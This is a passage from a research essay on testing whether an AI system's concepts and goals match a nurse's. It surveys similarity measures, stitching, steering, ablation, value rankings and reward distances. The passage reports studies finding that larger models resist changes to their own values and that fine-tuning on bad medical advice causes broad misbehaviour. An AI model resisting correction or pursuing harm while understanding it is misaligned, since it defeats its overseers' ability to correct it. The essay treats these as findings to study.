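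Matching concepts can also refer to different things in ordinary settings. Suppose two hospitals run identical copies of a system, and each copy calls its hospital's usual sedative "the blue ampoule". If the hospitals' suppliers put different sedatives in blue ampoules, the copies' concepts match perfectly but refer to different drugs. An order to keep the blue ampoule away from a patient with a certain allergy could then protect the patient at one hospital but not at the other. Goals that refer to the agent itself cause the same problem.

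The best reply to all these cases is that rich, uneven structure leaves few good matches. Fifteen points can be paired with fifteen others in more than a trillion ways, and one pairing may fit far better than the rest. A concept's place among other concepts can therefore be enough to find its counterpart in another system, which is more than Fodor allowed. But even a unique match between two systems doesn't pick out anything in the world, and more structure won't help, because duplicates share all their structure.

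A tester who wants to protect patients has no reason to exclude all information about what concepts refer to. The tester could label only concepts whose pairing nobody doubts, such as "burn", "bed rail" and "blue ampoule", after checking what each refers to on that ward, and leave "harm", "help" and "consent" unlabelled. Known pairs improved both ABSURDIST and the matching of images with captions, and they would help to rule out mirror images. If the system's "harm" then ended up next to the nurse's "complaint", the ward manager would know that the system had learned to avoid complaints rather than harm.

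## Checking that matched states do the same work

Even if the system's concept of harm matches the nurse's, the match may only mean that the two concepts have similar neighbours. Conceptual role also includes what a concept causes, such as a refusal to hold a patient down, and distances between activation patterns don't measure that.

Two copies of system A from the worked example could have identical hidden layers but use them differently. A's two hidden units give harm (0, 0), pain (1, 0), help (0, 4) and money (3, 4). Suppose one copy outputs the sum of the two units, which is 0, 1, 4 and 7 for the four words, and the other outputs only the second unit, which is 0, 0, 4 and 4. The distances between their hidden states correlate perfectly, but the second copy's behavior can't depend on the difference between harm and pain.

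Distances can also change without any change in the outputs. If we multiply the first unit's activation in the first copy by 10 and divide the strength of its connection to the output by 10, the copy still produces 0, 1, 4 and 7. But the distance between harm and pain rises from 1 to 10, and the correlation between the new and original distances falls to about 0.30. A tester who looks only at distances could therefore pass a system that uses its concepts differently from the nurse, or fail one that uses them the same way.

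### Similar arrangement, different use

*Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) showed how the first error can arise with RSA, the rank-based comparison of distances. Light bulbs and glossy balloons are alike in shape and shine, and dogs differ from them in both. A system that registers only shape would therefore arrange these things in much the same way as one that registers only shine.

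To test this, they trained one network to sort ordinary photographs into ten categories, such as dogs and ships. They trained a second network on the same photographs, each with one added pixel whose position depended on the category. Categories that the first network placed close together had pixels that were close together too. The second network came to rely entirely on the pixel. It sorted the altered photographs perfectly, but its accuracy was little better than chance when the pixel was missing. Yet on the altered photographs, it resembled the first network about as closely as two normally trained networks resemble each other.

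A network that relied on a small patch in each image also matched recordings from the visual cortex of macaques as well as a normally trained network did. Fitting the patches to the recordings may seem contrived, so in another study the researchers positioned the pixels using only ordinary groupings of the categories, such as living things near the bottom of the picture and inanimate things near the top. This was enough for the network to match recordings from the human visual cortex as well as a normally trained network did. Most picture collections have groupings like these, and many features of the pictures follow them.

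Dujmović and colleagues don't claim that such features explain any published result. They recommend using more varied images and running experiments that change one feature at a time. Such experiments should work if the researcher suspects the right feature, because the similarity scores dropped when the pixel was missing. At the hospital, staff probably write longer reports about worse injuries, so a system that registered only a report's length might arrange incidents much as a nurse would. The tester could check for this by giving the system and a nurse a long report about a stubbed toe and a two-line report about a broken hip.

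*Convergence Without Understanding*, from May 2026, looked for a similar gap in 16 language models with between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths). The models attempted 800 problems about mathematics, science, common misconceptions and everyday situations. The main results come from the 14 smaller models:

| Comparison | CKA | Shared neighbours |
|---|---|---|
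| Problems that at most 4 of the 14 models solved | 0.897 | 0.645 |
| Problems that at least 10 of them solved | 0.830 | 0.584 |
| Trained models, all problems | 0.612 | 0.435 |
| Untrained models, all problems | 0.864 | 0.592 |

The models' activations were most similar on the problems that most of the models got wrong. Pairs of models that gave different answers to a problem had more similar activations (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). The proposed explanation, supported only by a correlation, is that models spread their attention thinly over all the words of a hard problem, which limits how much any model can differ from the others.

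The result also doesn't hold in every domain. In mathematics it was reversed, with hard problems scoring 0.76 and easy ones 0.89, and for everyday situations the difference was only 0.007. The CKA scores are uncalibrated, and CKA tends to be higher with fewer probes. That may be why the hard and easy groups, with about 200 problems each, both scored above 0.8 even though all 800 problems together scored 0.612. But the number of shared neighbours depends much less on how many probes are used, and it shows the same two differences.

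The paper also reports that similarity falls from 0.875 to 0.274 after the layer where a model's activations first indicate whether its answer will be correct. This fall is hard to reconcile with the score of 0.917 that the paper gives for deep layers in general. If it holds up, it would be strong evidence that models process problems similarly at first and then differently. The safer conclusion is that high similarity on difficult cases, such as the confused patient, may only mean that neither system could determine what to do.

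### Different arrangement, same use

Stretching one unit of system A and shrinking its output connection is a simple case of a general result. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer whose outputs are weighted sums of their inputs, and worked out exactly which connection strengths let such a network do a given task as well as possible. They found that the hidden activations can be almost arbitrary, because the output layer can undo nearly any change the first layer makes to them.

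In one example, the network had to learn where items belong in a hierarchy. The researchers chose connection strengths that made the hidden activations form the shape of an elephant when plotted, without changing the network's answers. They then adjusted a more realistic network, which recognised handwritten digits, until its activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants. Its classifications of the training images did not change.

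Braun and colleagues also examined the method most of the brain studies used, predicting one system's activations from another's. How well this worked depended mainly on which type of solution each network had found, and only slightly on whether they did the same task.

Large internal differences between networks can also arise without anyone aiming for them. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. Visitors picked their favourites from 15 pictures at a time, and the program produced mutated offspring. A small network drew each picture by taking the position of each point and giving its colour. The researchers trained a second network of the same design in the usual way to draw one of these pictures, a skull. The two skulls looked identical, but the networks differed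 greatly inside.

The networks were very different inside. The bred network had left-right symmetry from its early layers, and separate units for features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network had no symmetry until its output. When the researchers altered single connections in the bred network, a change might move the mouth up or down or make the skull wink, whereas in the trained network it just distorted the picture.

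So a low similarity score for two systems that behave the same isn't always a mistake. It could be a false alarm if the hospital uses its AI system exactly as delivered, but the internal difference could matter a lot if the developer keeps training the system, because training changes connection strengths. Kumar and colleagues studied only a few drawings, and they present the result as a reason to look for similar disorder in large models. They mention a possible sign of it: GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as nine things, but in all three attempts counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as ten animals.

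### Joining two networks

A more direct way to find out whether two networks use their activations alike is *stitching*, which joins the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. In the terms of *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024), the early layers are the source and the later layers are the receiver. The procedure has three steps:

1. Choose a layer in each network and freeze all the connection strengths.
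2. Train a small connecting layer that converts the source's activations into activations the receiver can use.
3. Compare the joined network's performance with that of the network the receiver came from.

If the joined network does as well, the source's activations contain the information the receiver uses, and a simple conversion can put it in a usable form. But the result can depend too much on the connecting layer. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that small image networks could perform well even when the source's activations came from a much later stage of processing than the receiver's usual input. They suspected that the connecting layer was producing different activations that happened to give similar results, rather than reproducing the receiver's usual ones.

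*Model Alignment Search* (2025) adds that a successful connection can ignore variation that normally occurs in the receiving network. The copy of system A that uses only its second unit is an extreme case. It would accept activations in which harm and pain were the same, because it never uses the difference between them.

*Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that simple methods of stitching large vision models together fail. Even when the models' states matched closely at the join, they could still differ in the final layers, especially if the join was early, presumably because the remaining layers can magnify small differences.

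Two versions of the same model are easier to join because they share a design and a starting point and need no connecting layer. *Represented but misread* (2026) used this to find where further training had changed a 32-layer language model called Apertus. The models were tested on the authorship of textbook summaries. A score of 0 meant that a model could not tell them apart, and a negative score meant that it tended to get them backwards. The original model scored 0.43. A combination of its first 8 layers and the retrained version's other 24 scored 0.59, so the retrained upper layers could still do this work. The reverse combination scored −0.50. The important changes were therefore in the early layers. A hospital could ask for a test like this whenever the developer updates its system.

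### Carrying a change across

Another check is to change something in one system and see whether the corresponding change has the same effect in the other. Researchers can *steer* a model by adding a fixed pattern to its activations while it runs, which shifts its state in a chosen direction, for example from false answers towards true ones. Such directions often have the same effect when transferred between models of one family. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports that directions from two smaller Llama 3 models mostly showed similar trends in a larger one.

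Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tried this between different model families and between language and vision. For each word, they calculated the direction in a layer that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word. They then found the rotation that best matched two models' directions for 6,000 words, and used it to carry the directions for 300 other words from one model to the other.

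The researchers compared the side effects of steering as well as its intended effect. Steering a model towards "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, and by more than "carburetor". Over 56 pairings of 17 language models, the side effects of a direction carried over by rotation had a rank correlation with those of the receiving model's own direction of 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. The best linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space, reached 0.85 and 0.78. When the researchers shuffled the words before fitting the rotation, the correlation disappeared. Since a rotation leaves distances and angles unchanged, its success is good evidence that these models arrange the effects of words in similar ways.

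The method also worked on a model that takes in images. The researchers showed it a picture of two dogs side by side and added a direction from a language model, such as the one from "dog" to "elephant", to one half of the image. In 92% of these tests, the model reported the new object in that half only.

Directions transferred less well between language models and image classifiers that had never been trained on text. The target became more likely in all 437 pairs, whichever of the two models the direction came from, but the increase was only 20% to 23% of what the receiving model's own direction produced. About two thirds of that increase also went to closely related categories.

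Some other vision models had activations that aligned with those of language models, but their effects did not align. With a classifier attached, one group scored 0.140 on shared neighbours, below the 0.174 for models with randomised layers. This looks like the first kind of error in real systems. However, these models don't output categories of their own, so the result may partly reflect the classifier the researchers attached.

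A concept can also be easier to find in another model than to use there. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared *probes*, which are directions used to detect a concept, with directions used for steering, testing truthfulness and positive sentiment in three language models. At strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally, steering for truthfulness with the best probe had 21% to 64% of the effect of steering with the difference between the average activations for true and false answers.

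When Sadeghi and Becker transferred probes and steering directions from one model to another, the probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probes. The steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect, and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Nine of the 12 comparisons were inconclusive by criteria set in advance, and part of the loss may have come from the conversion between models, which the researchers had fitted to neutral text. Still, a tester who can detect refusals the same way in two systems should not assume that refusals affect both systems' behavior in the same way.

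### Taking a feature away

Steering shows that a state *can* affect what a system does. Researchers test whether the system normally depends on that state by removing it and seeing what goes wrong, which is called *ablation*. A tester could remove the state that distinguishes refused from accepted treatment in each of two AI systems, then compare which judgements each system gets wrong afterwards. If one starts approving forced sedation and the other's judgements don't change, the matched states were not doing the same work.

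The evidence from this check is thin. *Convergence Without Understanding* trained a probe to predict from one model's activations whether that model's answer would be correct. Applied to other models, the probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the part of each model's activations that carried this information changed only 1.5% of answers, or 5.5% in a second test on the 224 problems that at least ten models had solved.

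They concluded that the models share information about correctness but hardly use it. They may be right, but the shared signal was weak, and the 1.5% figure is less reliable because all 14 models solved only five problems. The method would also miss information that a model stores in a more complicated form. A sign that an answer is wrong also need not be part of what produces the answer. A student's nervousness may reveal that she is guessing, but calming her down won't improve her guess. Finally, the experiment measured how many answers each model changed, but the tester needs to know whether two systems change the same answers.

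### What a tester can do with a person

None of these checks works fully when one of the two systems is a person. Stitching is impossible because nobody can connect an AI system's activations to the rest of a nurse's brain. Magnetic or electrical stimulation can alter what people perceive and do, but it affects too many neurons at once to make a nurse see a patient as slightly less willing. Strokes and injuries sometimes remove a specific ability, but researchers can't choose which one, and they can't deliberately cause such damage to test an AI system.

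The tester can change the situation. The paired cases that differ only in whether the patient refuses show how the refusal affects the nurse's judgement, but not the process behind that effect.

The tester can also intervene on the AI system. The tester finds the average difference between the system's activations for refused and accepted treatment, then adds that difference to its activations while it reads about a patient who accepted a sedative. If the system now objects to the sedative about as strongly as the nurse objects when a patient refuses, its internal state for refusal affects it roughly as a refusal affects her. If it merely uses the word "refused" more often and still recommends the sedative, the state has a different effect.

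### The disjunction problem

Gilad Landau and Aviv Keren argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that alignment between systems cannot settle what their states are about, and that researchers must also examine how each system uses those states. They start with a problem that Fodor raised for the idea that a state is about whatever causes it. Suppose a pattern of brain activity occurs when someone sees a dog, and occasionally when she sees a horse in poor light. We would say she mistook the horse for a dog, but if the pattern is about whatever causes it, then it is about dogs or horses in poor light, and she made no mistake. This is called the *disjunction problem* because of the "or" in what the pattern is about.

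Deciding how far back to trace the cause raises a similar difficulty. The dog reflects light, the light forms an image on the retina, and the image leads to the brain activity. We can't determine from causation alone which of these the activity is about.

Comparing two systems does not help with either difficulty. If both respond to horses in poor light as they do to dogs, their arrangements become more alike. We cannot tell from the similarity score whether both are mistaking horses for dogs or correctly applying some odd category that also includes a few horses.

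Some philosophers answer Fodor by tying a state's content to its function. On their theories, a state is about dogs if it evolved to help the animal deal with dogs, no matter how often horses trigger it. AI systems did not evolve, so they seem to be in the same position as Swampman. In this thought experiment by the philosopher Donald Davidson, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact duplicate of a living person. Swampman has no evolutionary past, so the strictest of these theories imply that none of his thoughts are about anything.

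In later work, Shea accepts this for Swampman's first moments. But he allows states to gain functions through learning, design and feedback as well as evolution, so Swampman's thoughts could soon be about things, and an AI system's states could be too. On this view, what a state is about depends partly on what later processes do with it. Landau and Keren conclude that researchers should identify which states carry content, how they contribute to success and failure at particular tasks, and which parts of the system use them. They doubt that it makes sense to ask what a state represents apart from any task.

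This would help at the hospital. Suppose one state in the system becomes active for injuries and for written complaints. If later layers use it to decide who needs an X-ray, its connection with injuries explains why the system succeeds. If they use it to decide which families should get an apology, its connection with complaints explains the success instead. Two systems could contain the same state, with the same neighbours, and one could use it to assign X-rays while the other uses it to assign apologies.

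Mamak and Miłkowski (2025), in *Meaning from matching*, argue that structural similarity can contribute to content, but only when the system uses the similarity to guide action and can detect its own errors. A frog that swallows a dummy instead of a bug doesn't seem to notice that anything is wrong, so they doubt that its bug detector represents anything. This suggests another test for the ward. The tester could tell the system that a complaint was about a different ward and that the patient in question was unhurt. A system that tracks injuries should then revise its judgment about whether harm had occurred.

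### In defence of similarity measures

A defender of similarity measures can start by pointing out how much effort the most dramatic counterexamples took. The researchers had to plant the telltale pixels and force the activations into the shape of elephants. Braun and colleagues themselves found a reason why such arrangements might be rare. Take a hidden unit with activation *h* and an output connection of strength *w*, and suppose that the task fixes the product *hw* at 1. If small random errors affect the connection strengths before and after the unit, and are equally large in both places, the expected squared error in the output is roughly proportional to

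*h*² + *w*²

The sum *h*² + *w*² is 2 when *h* and *w* are both 1, but 100.01 when *h* is 10 and *w* is 0.1. The stretched version of system A is therefore much more fragile than the original. In the simple networks studied, the solutions that best withstand such errors all have the same similarities between inputs, and the task determines those similarities. Solutions that do well on new data or cope with noisy inputs need not share them.

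If brains and trained networks are robust in this way, arrangement and use will tend to go together. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) also links the two mathematically, showing that alignment scores of the same general kind as CKA can put an upper bound on the error that stitching introduces. But the trained skull network is a reason not to rely on arrangement and use going together, since an ordinary training method produced its disorder.

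The defender's stronger argument is that a similarity measure can compare more than activations. Murphy and Brostow applied a version of CKA to the directions that make words more likely, to compare how the effects of words were arranged. In late layers, different families of language models scored 0.78 on average, against 0.002 when the researchers shuffled the words. If conceptual role includes effects, the test should measure them too, and the copy of system A that ignores the difference between harm and pain would then fail.

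Checking that matched states also have the same causes, effects and corrections seems to me the right answer to the charge that similarity measures ignore use, but it doesn't solve the disjunction problem. Two states could match in all these ways and we could still be unsure what either is about. A defender of the measure can reply that it is meant to show whether two systems share a conceptual role, and that what their concepts refer to is a separate question.

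It also matters which effects the tester measures, because a system could use the word "harm" correctly and still recommend the sedative. On the ward, the tester could ask the nurse and the system what they would do in each situation, then compare how their responses group the situations. If the nurse would sit with the confused patient and the system would sedate him, a close match between their similarity ratings should not reassure the tester that they share goals.

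## Applying the test to goals

Suppose the hospital's system passes every check so far for the concept of harm. Its concept has the same neighbours as the nurse's, refers to the same events on the ward and leads to the same judgements about who has come to harm. A poisoner also needs a very good concept of harm, so the system could share the nurse's concept and still be indifferent to harm, or even seek it.

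### Concept, pursuit and ranking

The claim that a person and an AI system share a goal covers three things, and a tester can find any one without the others. The *concept* is what the goal is about. *Pursuit* is whether the agent brings it about, prevents it or ignores it. *Ranking* is where that outcome stands among the others the agent could bring about.

People can share a concept but have different goals. Two chess players have the same concept of White winning, but one is trying to make it happen and the other is trying to stop it. People who share goals can also rank them differently. Two nurses can both want their patients to be safe and free to move about, yet disagree about which matters more when a confused patient is heading for the stairs.

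Similarity measures give the most direct evidence about whether an AI system shares a human concept. To find out whether the system pursues the goal that the concept describes, a tester has to look at what the system does and what drives it. The tester can see how the system ranks its goals only when the system has to give up one for another.

### Goals about oneself

Two agents who each want "that I not get the blame" have goals that match in role but can conflict. Similarly, if Ann and Ben each want "that I get the coin" and there is only one coin, their goals conflict because Ann wants Ann to get it and Ben wants Ben to get it.

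Two goals can also have the same content but play different roles. If Ann and Ben both want Ann to have the coin, her goal leads her to reach for it, while his leads him to step back. So for goals that mention the agent, matching roles are neither sufficient nor necessary for shared content.

In experiments, two models can give the same answers without sharing a goal if the outcomes refer to the model itself. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked language models to choose between outcomes, one of which was "You receive a pet parrot". If two models both rank it highly, their rankings look alike, but each model has ranked a different outcome, the one in which it gets the parrot. They also found that larger models were more opposed to future changes in their own values. Two models with opposite values could be equally opposed to such changes. A tester can avoid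 the problem by replacing "I" and "you" with names, so that "that I not get the blame" becomes "that the system on Ward 3 not get the blame".

### How models arrange values

Psychologists already have a map of human values that researchers can compare with a model's. Shalom Schwartz's theory has ten basic values (19 in a later version), such as benevolence, security, power and self-direction, and places them in a circle. People who care a lot about one value, such as achievement, tend to care about its neighbours too, such as power. Values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, conflict. The circle appears when researchers plot questionnaire answers, placing two values close together if the same people tend to rate both highly.

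In *Do LLMs have Consistent Values?*, Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues (2024) gave six language models a 57-item questionnaire of this kind, 300 times for each of five prompts. They compared the resulting maps with one from 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups by rotating each map to fit the human one and adding up the squared gaps, so a perfect fit would score 0. With the plain questionnaire, GPT-4 scored 0.92 and Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.61. When the prompt told the models to answer as a person who held a particular value, which varied between runs, the scores improved to 0.23 and 0.10.

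Telling a model to prize one value generally raised its ratings of neighbouring values and lowered its ratings of those across the circle. So the models knew what else a person with that value would care about, but this doesn't show that they held the value themselves, just as a novelist can write a convincing miser without being one. *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) also prompted models with values and reports the same circular pattern in every model.

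A system doesn't need to answer questions to have much of this structure. Pellert, Lechner and colleagues (2025), in *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items*, used embeddings of the questionnaire's items and subtracted the average embedding from each one to remove what all the items had in common. The remaining similarities accounted for 55% of the variation in how strongly different values correlate across people. Embedding models don't recommend or refuse anything, so this is a fairly pure case of having concepts of values without pursuing those values.

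*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) identified the directions in language models' activations that express each value. Part of what it found was shared between the values a model expresses by default and the values it is prompted to express. The shared part followed Schwartz's order, with two dimensions explaining 72.5% of the variation, but the part that differed did not. The humanlike structure is therefore in the part a model uses both for its own values and for values it is only acting out.

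Harm itself gives a less tidy result. Moral foundations theory, another account from psychology, pairs each of five virtues with a vice, such as care with harm and fairness with cheating. *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models* (2026) averaged the activations for each virtue and each vice in 23 models, then measured whether the two averages pointed in opposite directions (−1) or the same direction (1):

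| Pair | Average similarity | Models with a positive score |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctity and degradation | −0.75 | 0 of 23 |
| Loyalty and betrayal | −0.56 | 2 |
| Fairness and cheating | −0.29 | 4 |
| Care and harm | 0.31 | 18 |
| Authority and subversion | 0.65 | 21 |

The paper takes a positive score to mean that a model fails to separate the virtue from the vice, but this may not follow. Care and harm come up in the same settings, among patients, children and injuries, so their averages can point in a similar direction overall and still differ clearly in one respect. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) measured activations along axes drawn from moral vignettes and reports that models separate moral concepts much as people do. Both findings could be right if models represent care and harm similarly but can still tell them apart. A tester should check that a system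 can distinguish the two concepts before trusting it with either.

More capable models may not have more human-like concepts in every respect. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that larger models matched people's ratings of words better on most dimensions, but not on emotion or on whether a thing is alive, both of which matter a good deal to the concept of harm.

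### Humanlike concepts as a help in learning values

A humanlike arrangement of concepts might still make human goals easier to acquire. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated the actions for morality and nine other qualities, including honesty, compassion and difficulty, and also rated how similar the actions were to one another.

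A simple learning program then had to learn the ratings by trial and error. It worked from a table of how similar each pair of actions was according to one language model, not from the descriptions themselves. On each of 1,000 turns, it chose one of ten actions and received a reward based on the human rating. After learning from 25 actions, it had to choose among 25 new ones without further feedback.

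The more a language model's similarity table resembled people's, the better the program did on the new actions. The correlation was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. It was −0.24 for difficulty, perhaps because what counts as difficult depends on who is doing it. In a control experiment, the team gave the program a table based only on the length of each description. The program then chose immoral actions on 594 of the 1,000 learning turns, compared with 38 when it used people's similarity judgements.

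Wynn and colleagues call humanlike representations "helpful (although not sufficient)" for learning human values, and their mathematics shows why. One version of the program predicts the ratings of new actions as

*ŷ* = *K*\*ᵀ*K*⁻¹*y*

where *y* lists the ratings it has seen, *K* holds the similarities among the actions it has tried, and *K*\* holds the similarities between those and the new actions. If we reverse the sign of every rating in *y*, every prediction in *ŷ* reverses too. The same humanlike table would therefore help just as much if someone rewarded the program for doing what people condemn. The program got its goal from the reward, and the table only determined how well that goal carried over to new cases.

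### A shared direction for misbehaviour

Developers often *fine-tune* a finished model, which means training it further on a narrow set of examples. If the examples are harmful, such as bad medical advice, the model may also start to behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called *emergent misalignment*. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that separately fine-tuned versions of a model have a similar internal direction for this behaviour, which they found from average differences in activation.

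*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews the evidence for this direction. In one fine-tuned model, removing it at every layer cut the share of misaligned answers from 17% to 0.25%. This is the kind of causal check that matched states need. Removing the direction only from the changes made by fine-tuning cut the share to 13%, so most of those changes apparently lead to the direction later in the model's processing rather than writing it directly.

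The review also notes that every version came from the same original model. Similar changes to one starting point are much weaker evidence of a shared motive than two separately built systems arriving at the same motive would be. The same limit applies to *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), which compared three fine-tuned versions of one small model. It ranked their attention heads, the components that carry information from one word to another, by their contribution to the misbehaviour. Three of the top five heads were in the same places in all three versions, and activations from one version could partly replace those of another.

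These experiments suggest that what a model pursues can change while its concepts stay much the same. A model that reliably gives bad medical advice probably still represents which advice is bad, since otherwise it would sometimes give good advice by accident. If removing one direction restores most of its good behaviour, the fine-tuning can't have destroyed what it knew about medicine. The hospital could monitor activity along such a direction as a warning sign. But the absence of activity wouldn't show that the system pursues what the nurse pursues, and nobody has found a corresponding direction in a nurse's brain.

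Behaviour gives a more direct comparison with people. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 questions, each with four possible actions that served different Schwartz values. Four models were asked which action best served a named value and were right 88.7% of the time on average, so they had the concepts. The researchers also let ten models choose actions freely, then compared the values behind those choices with the values the models endorsed on a questionnaire. The correlation was only 0.32 for the models and little higher, 0.41, for people. Asking people or AI systems what they value is therefore a poor way to predict what they will do.

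### Whether models' rankings converge

Mazeika and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure rankings. They gave 23 models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes and had each model choose the one it preferred. To turn the choices into numbers, they assumed that each outcome has an average *utility*, or value to the model, of μ, with random variation of size σ around it. The chance that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

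*P* = Φ[(μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)]

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If *x* is ahead by 1 and both variations are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 92% of the time.

These numbers fitted the choices of capable models better than those of weaker ones. The largest models preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in fewer than 1% of sampled triads. More capable models also had more similar utilities. Mazeika and colleagues call this utility convergence and suspect that overlapping training data causes it. They compared models only with other models in that analysis, so they didn't test whether the models were converging on human rankings. One alarming finding was that GPT-4o's choices implied it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

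Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, tested whether such figures depend on the task the model is doing. They gave five models the choices both with no task and while the models were writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of outcomes across categories stayed the same, but the rates at which the models traded one outcome for another typically changed by a factor of 2.47. At that factor, an outcome that a model traded for ten lives in one setting could be traded for about four or twenty-five in another.

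*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) questions the assumption that each model has one ranking with random noise around it. Suppose a model prefers A to B 70% of the time and B to C 80% of the time. If the noise is the same for every outcome, the model should prefer A to C at least 80% of the time. The paper finds that models' inconsistencies have a pattern that noise can't explain, as if a model used different rankings on different occasions. This objection is serious, but Mazeika and colleagues let the noise vary between outcomes, which can by itself produce some cases where the rate for A over C falls below 80%.

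The way a model is asked about its values also affects how they are ranked. *STONIC* (2026) compared rankings based on ratings, forced choices and free answers. Ratings and forced choices gave fairly similar rankings, with a median rank correlation of 0.73, but ratings and free answers agreed less, with a correlation of 0.43. A nurse who read the system's ratings could easily be wrong about what it would say to a patient.

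Even agreement among models depends on the subject. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models choose between tasks and then start on the one they had chosen. The median correlation between pairs of models was 0.79 for the types of question they preferred, but only about 0.5 to 0.6 for the kinds of professional work. Models tended to agree more with others of similar capability. Huang and Diggans (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, found little consensus among nine models about flights, restaurants and consumer products. Perhaps models agree most where developers have trained them towards similar answers, which developers have little reason to do for choices such as airlines.

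Comparisons with people seem to conflict. In Huang and colleagues' advice questions, models' average values correlated with people's at 0.99. Every pair of models also correlated at 0.99 or more, but pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this contrast is probably noise, because each person answered only about 107 questions while the models answered thousands. If a person chose a value 10% of the time, that figure is uncertain by about 3 percentage points. But people also varied widely on the ordinary questionnaire, so noise is unlikely to explain all of the contrast.

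*Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 106 models with about 95,000 people from the World Values Survey and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. It measured how far apart two groups' values were, in both average and spread. The two most different countries were 0.484 apart, and most models were farther than that from even the nearest country. The models and the people answered different questions, which may account for some of the distance.

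The two results are compatible because a correlation doesn't depend on how large the scores are, whereas Zhang and colleagues' distance does. Huang and colleagues noticed that their models gave higher scores than people did but put the values in nearly the same order. This is again the difference between relational structure and metric geometry, and it matters in practice. A nurse and a system could both put safety above freedom, but it might take the risk of a broken hip for the nurse to lock a door and only the risk of a bruise for the system to do so.

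Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, came closer to giving people and models the same task. Their 35 participants sorted 140 moral statements into nine columns, with room for only eight statements in the top column, so they couldn't call everything important. Twelve models ranked the same statements, and the researchers divided the rankings into the same columns. Some models resembled people overall but differed from them in particular areas of value. But the overall scores are hard to interpret, because the human map came from differences between people and each model's map came from differences between its own repeated answers.

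A ranking may also have little influence on effort. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) compared the work models produced when a high-ranking outcome was at stake with their work when a low-ranking one was. Across 8,400 blind comparisons, the higher-ranked outcome did not reliably lead to better work, even though the models ranked the two outcomes far apart. So a tester who finds a humanlike ranking still has to check whether the system acts on it.

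### Distances between reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a *reward function* gives a number to each step an agent can take, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as possible. Comparing two reward functions looks like a way to compare goals directly. The best-known method is EPIC, from *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020). It first removes differences that can't affect which behaviour is best, such as a bonus for approaching a patient that the agent loses again on walking away. It then computes the correlation ρ between the two sets of rewards and converts it into a distance:

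*D* = √[(1 − ρ)/2]

The EPIC distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for unrelated ones and 1 for opposite ones. The two chess players would be at a distance of 1, although a comparison of their concepts would show no difference. The distance also gives an upper limit on *regret*, which is how much an agent loses under one reward function by acting optimally for the other.

EPIC does not account for how the environment works. *STARC* (2023) introduced a family of distances that account for which transitions the environment allows. In its experiments, these distances tracked the worst possible regret more closely than EPIC did.

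Both methods need a list of situations to which both reward functions apply. The distance between Ann's and Ben's rewards depends on this list. If the list has an entry for "I get the coin", their rewards match and the distance is 0. If it has entries for "Ann gets the coin" and "Ben gets the coin", their rewards are opposite and the distance is 1. With two computer programs, an engineer writes the list and nobody disputes it. But according to the publicity objection, a person and an AI system may have no common way of describing situations. If the nurse distinguishes patients who accepted a sedative from patients who refused one, and the system has only the concept of a sedated patient, their rewards don't apply to the same list.

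The tester can use a shared probe set for goals too, by writing descriptions and asking both the AI system and the human to score them. The resulting distance measures how differently they score those descriptions. How well it indicates whether they value the same things depends on how well their concepts match.

### Natural abstractions

An optimistic answer is that the world supplies the common description. The pressure and temperature of a balloon are enough to predict whether it will burst, without the position of every molecule in it. *Testing the natural abstraction hypothesis* (Wentworth, 2021) suggests that most of the world is like this, in that only a small part of the detail in any system matters far away from it, so a short summary can hold everything relevant. The *natural abstraction hypothesis* says that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same summaries, and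 that these are the objects and categories people care about.

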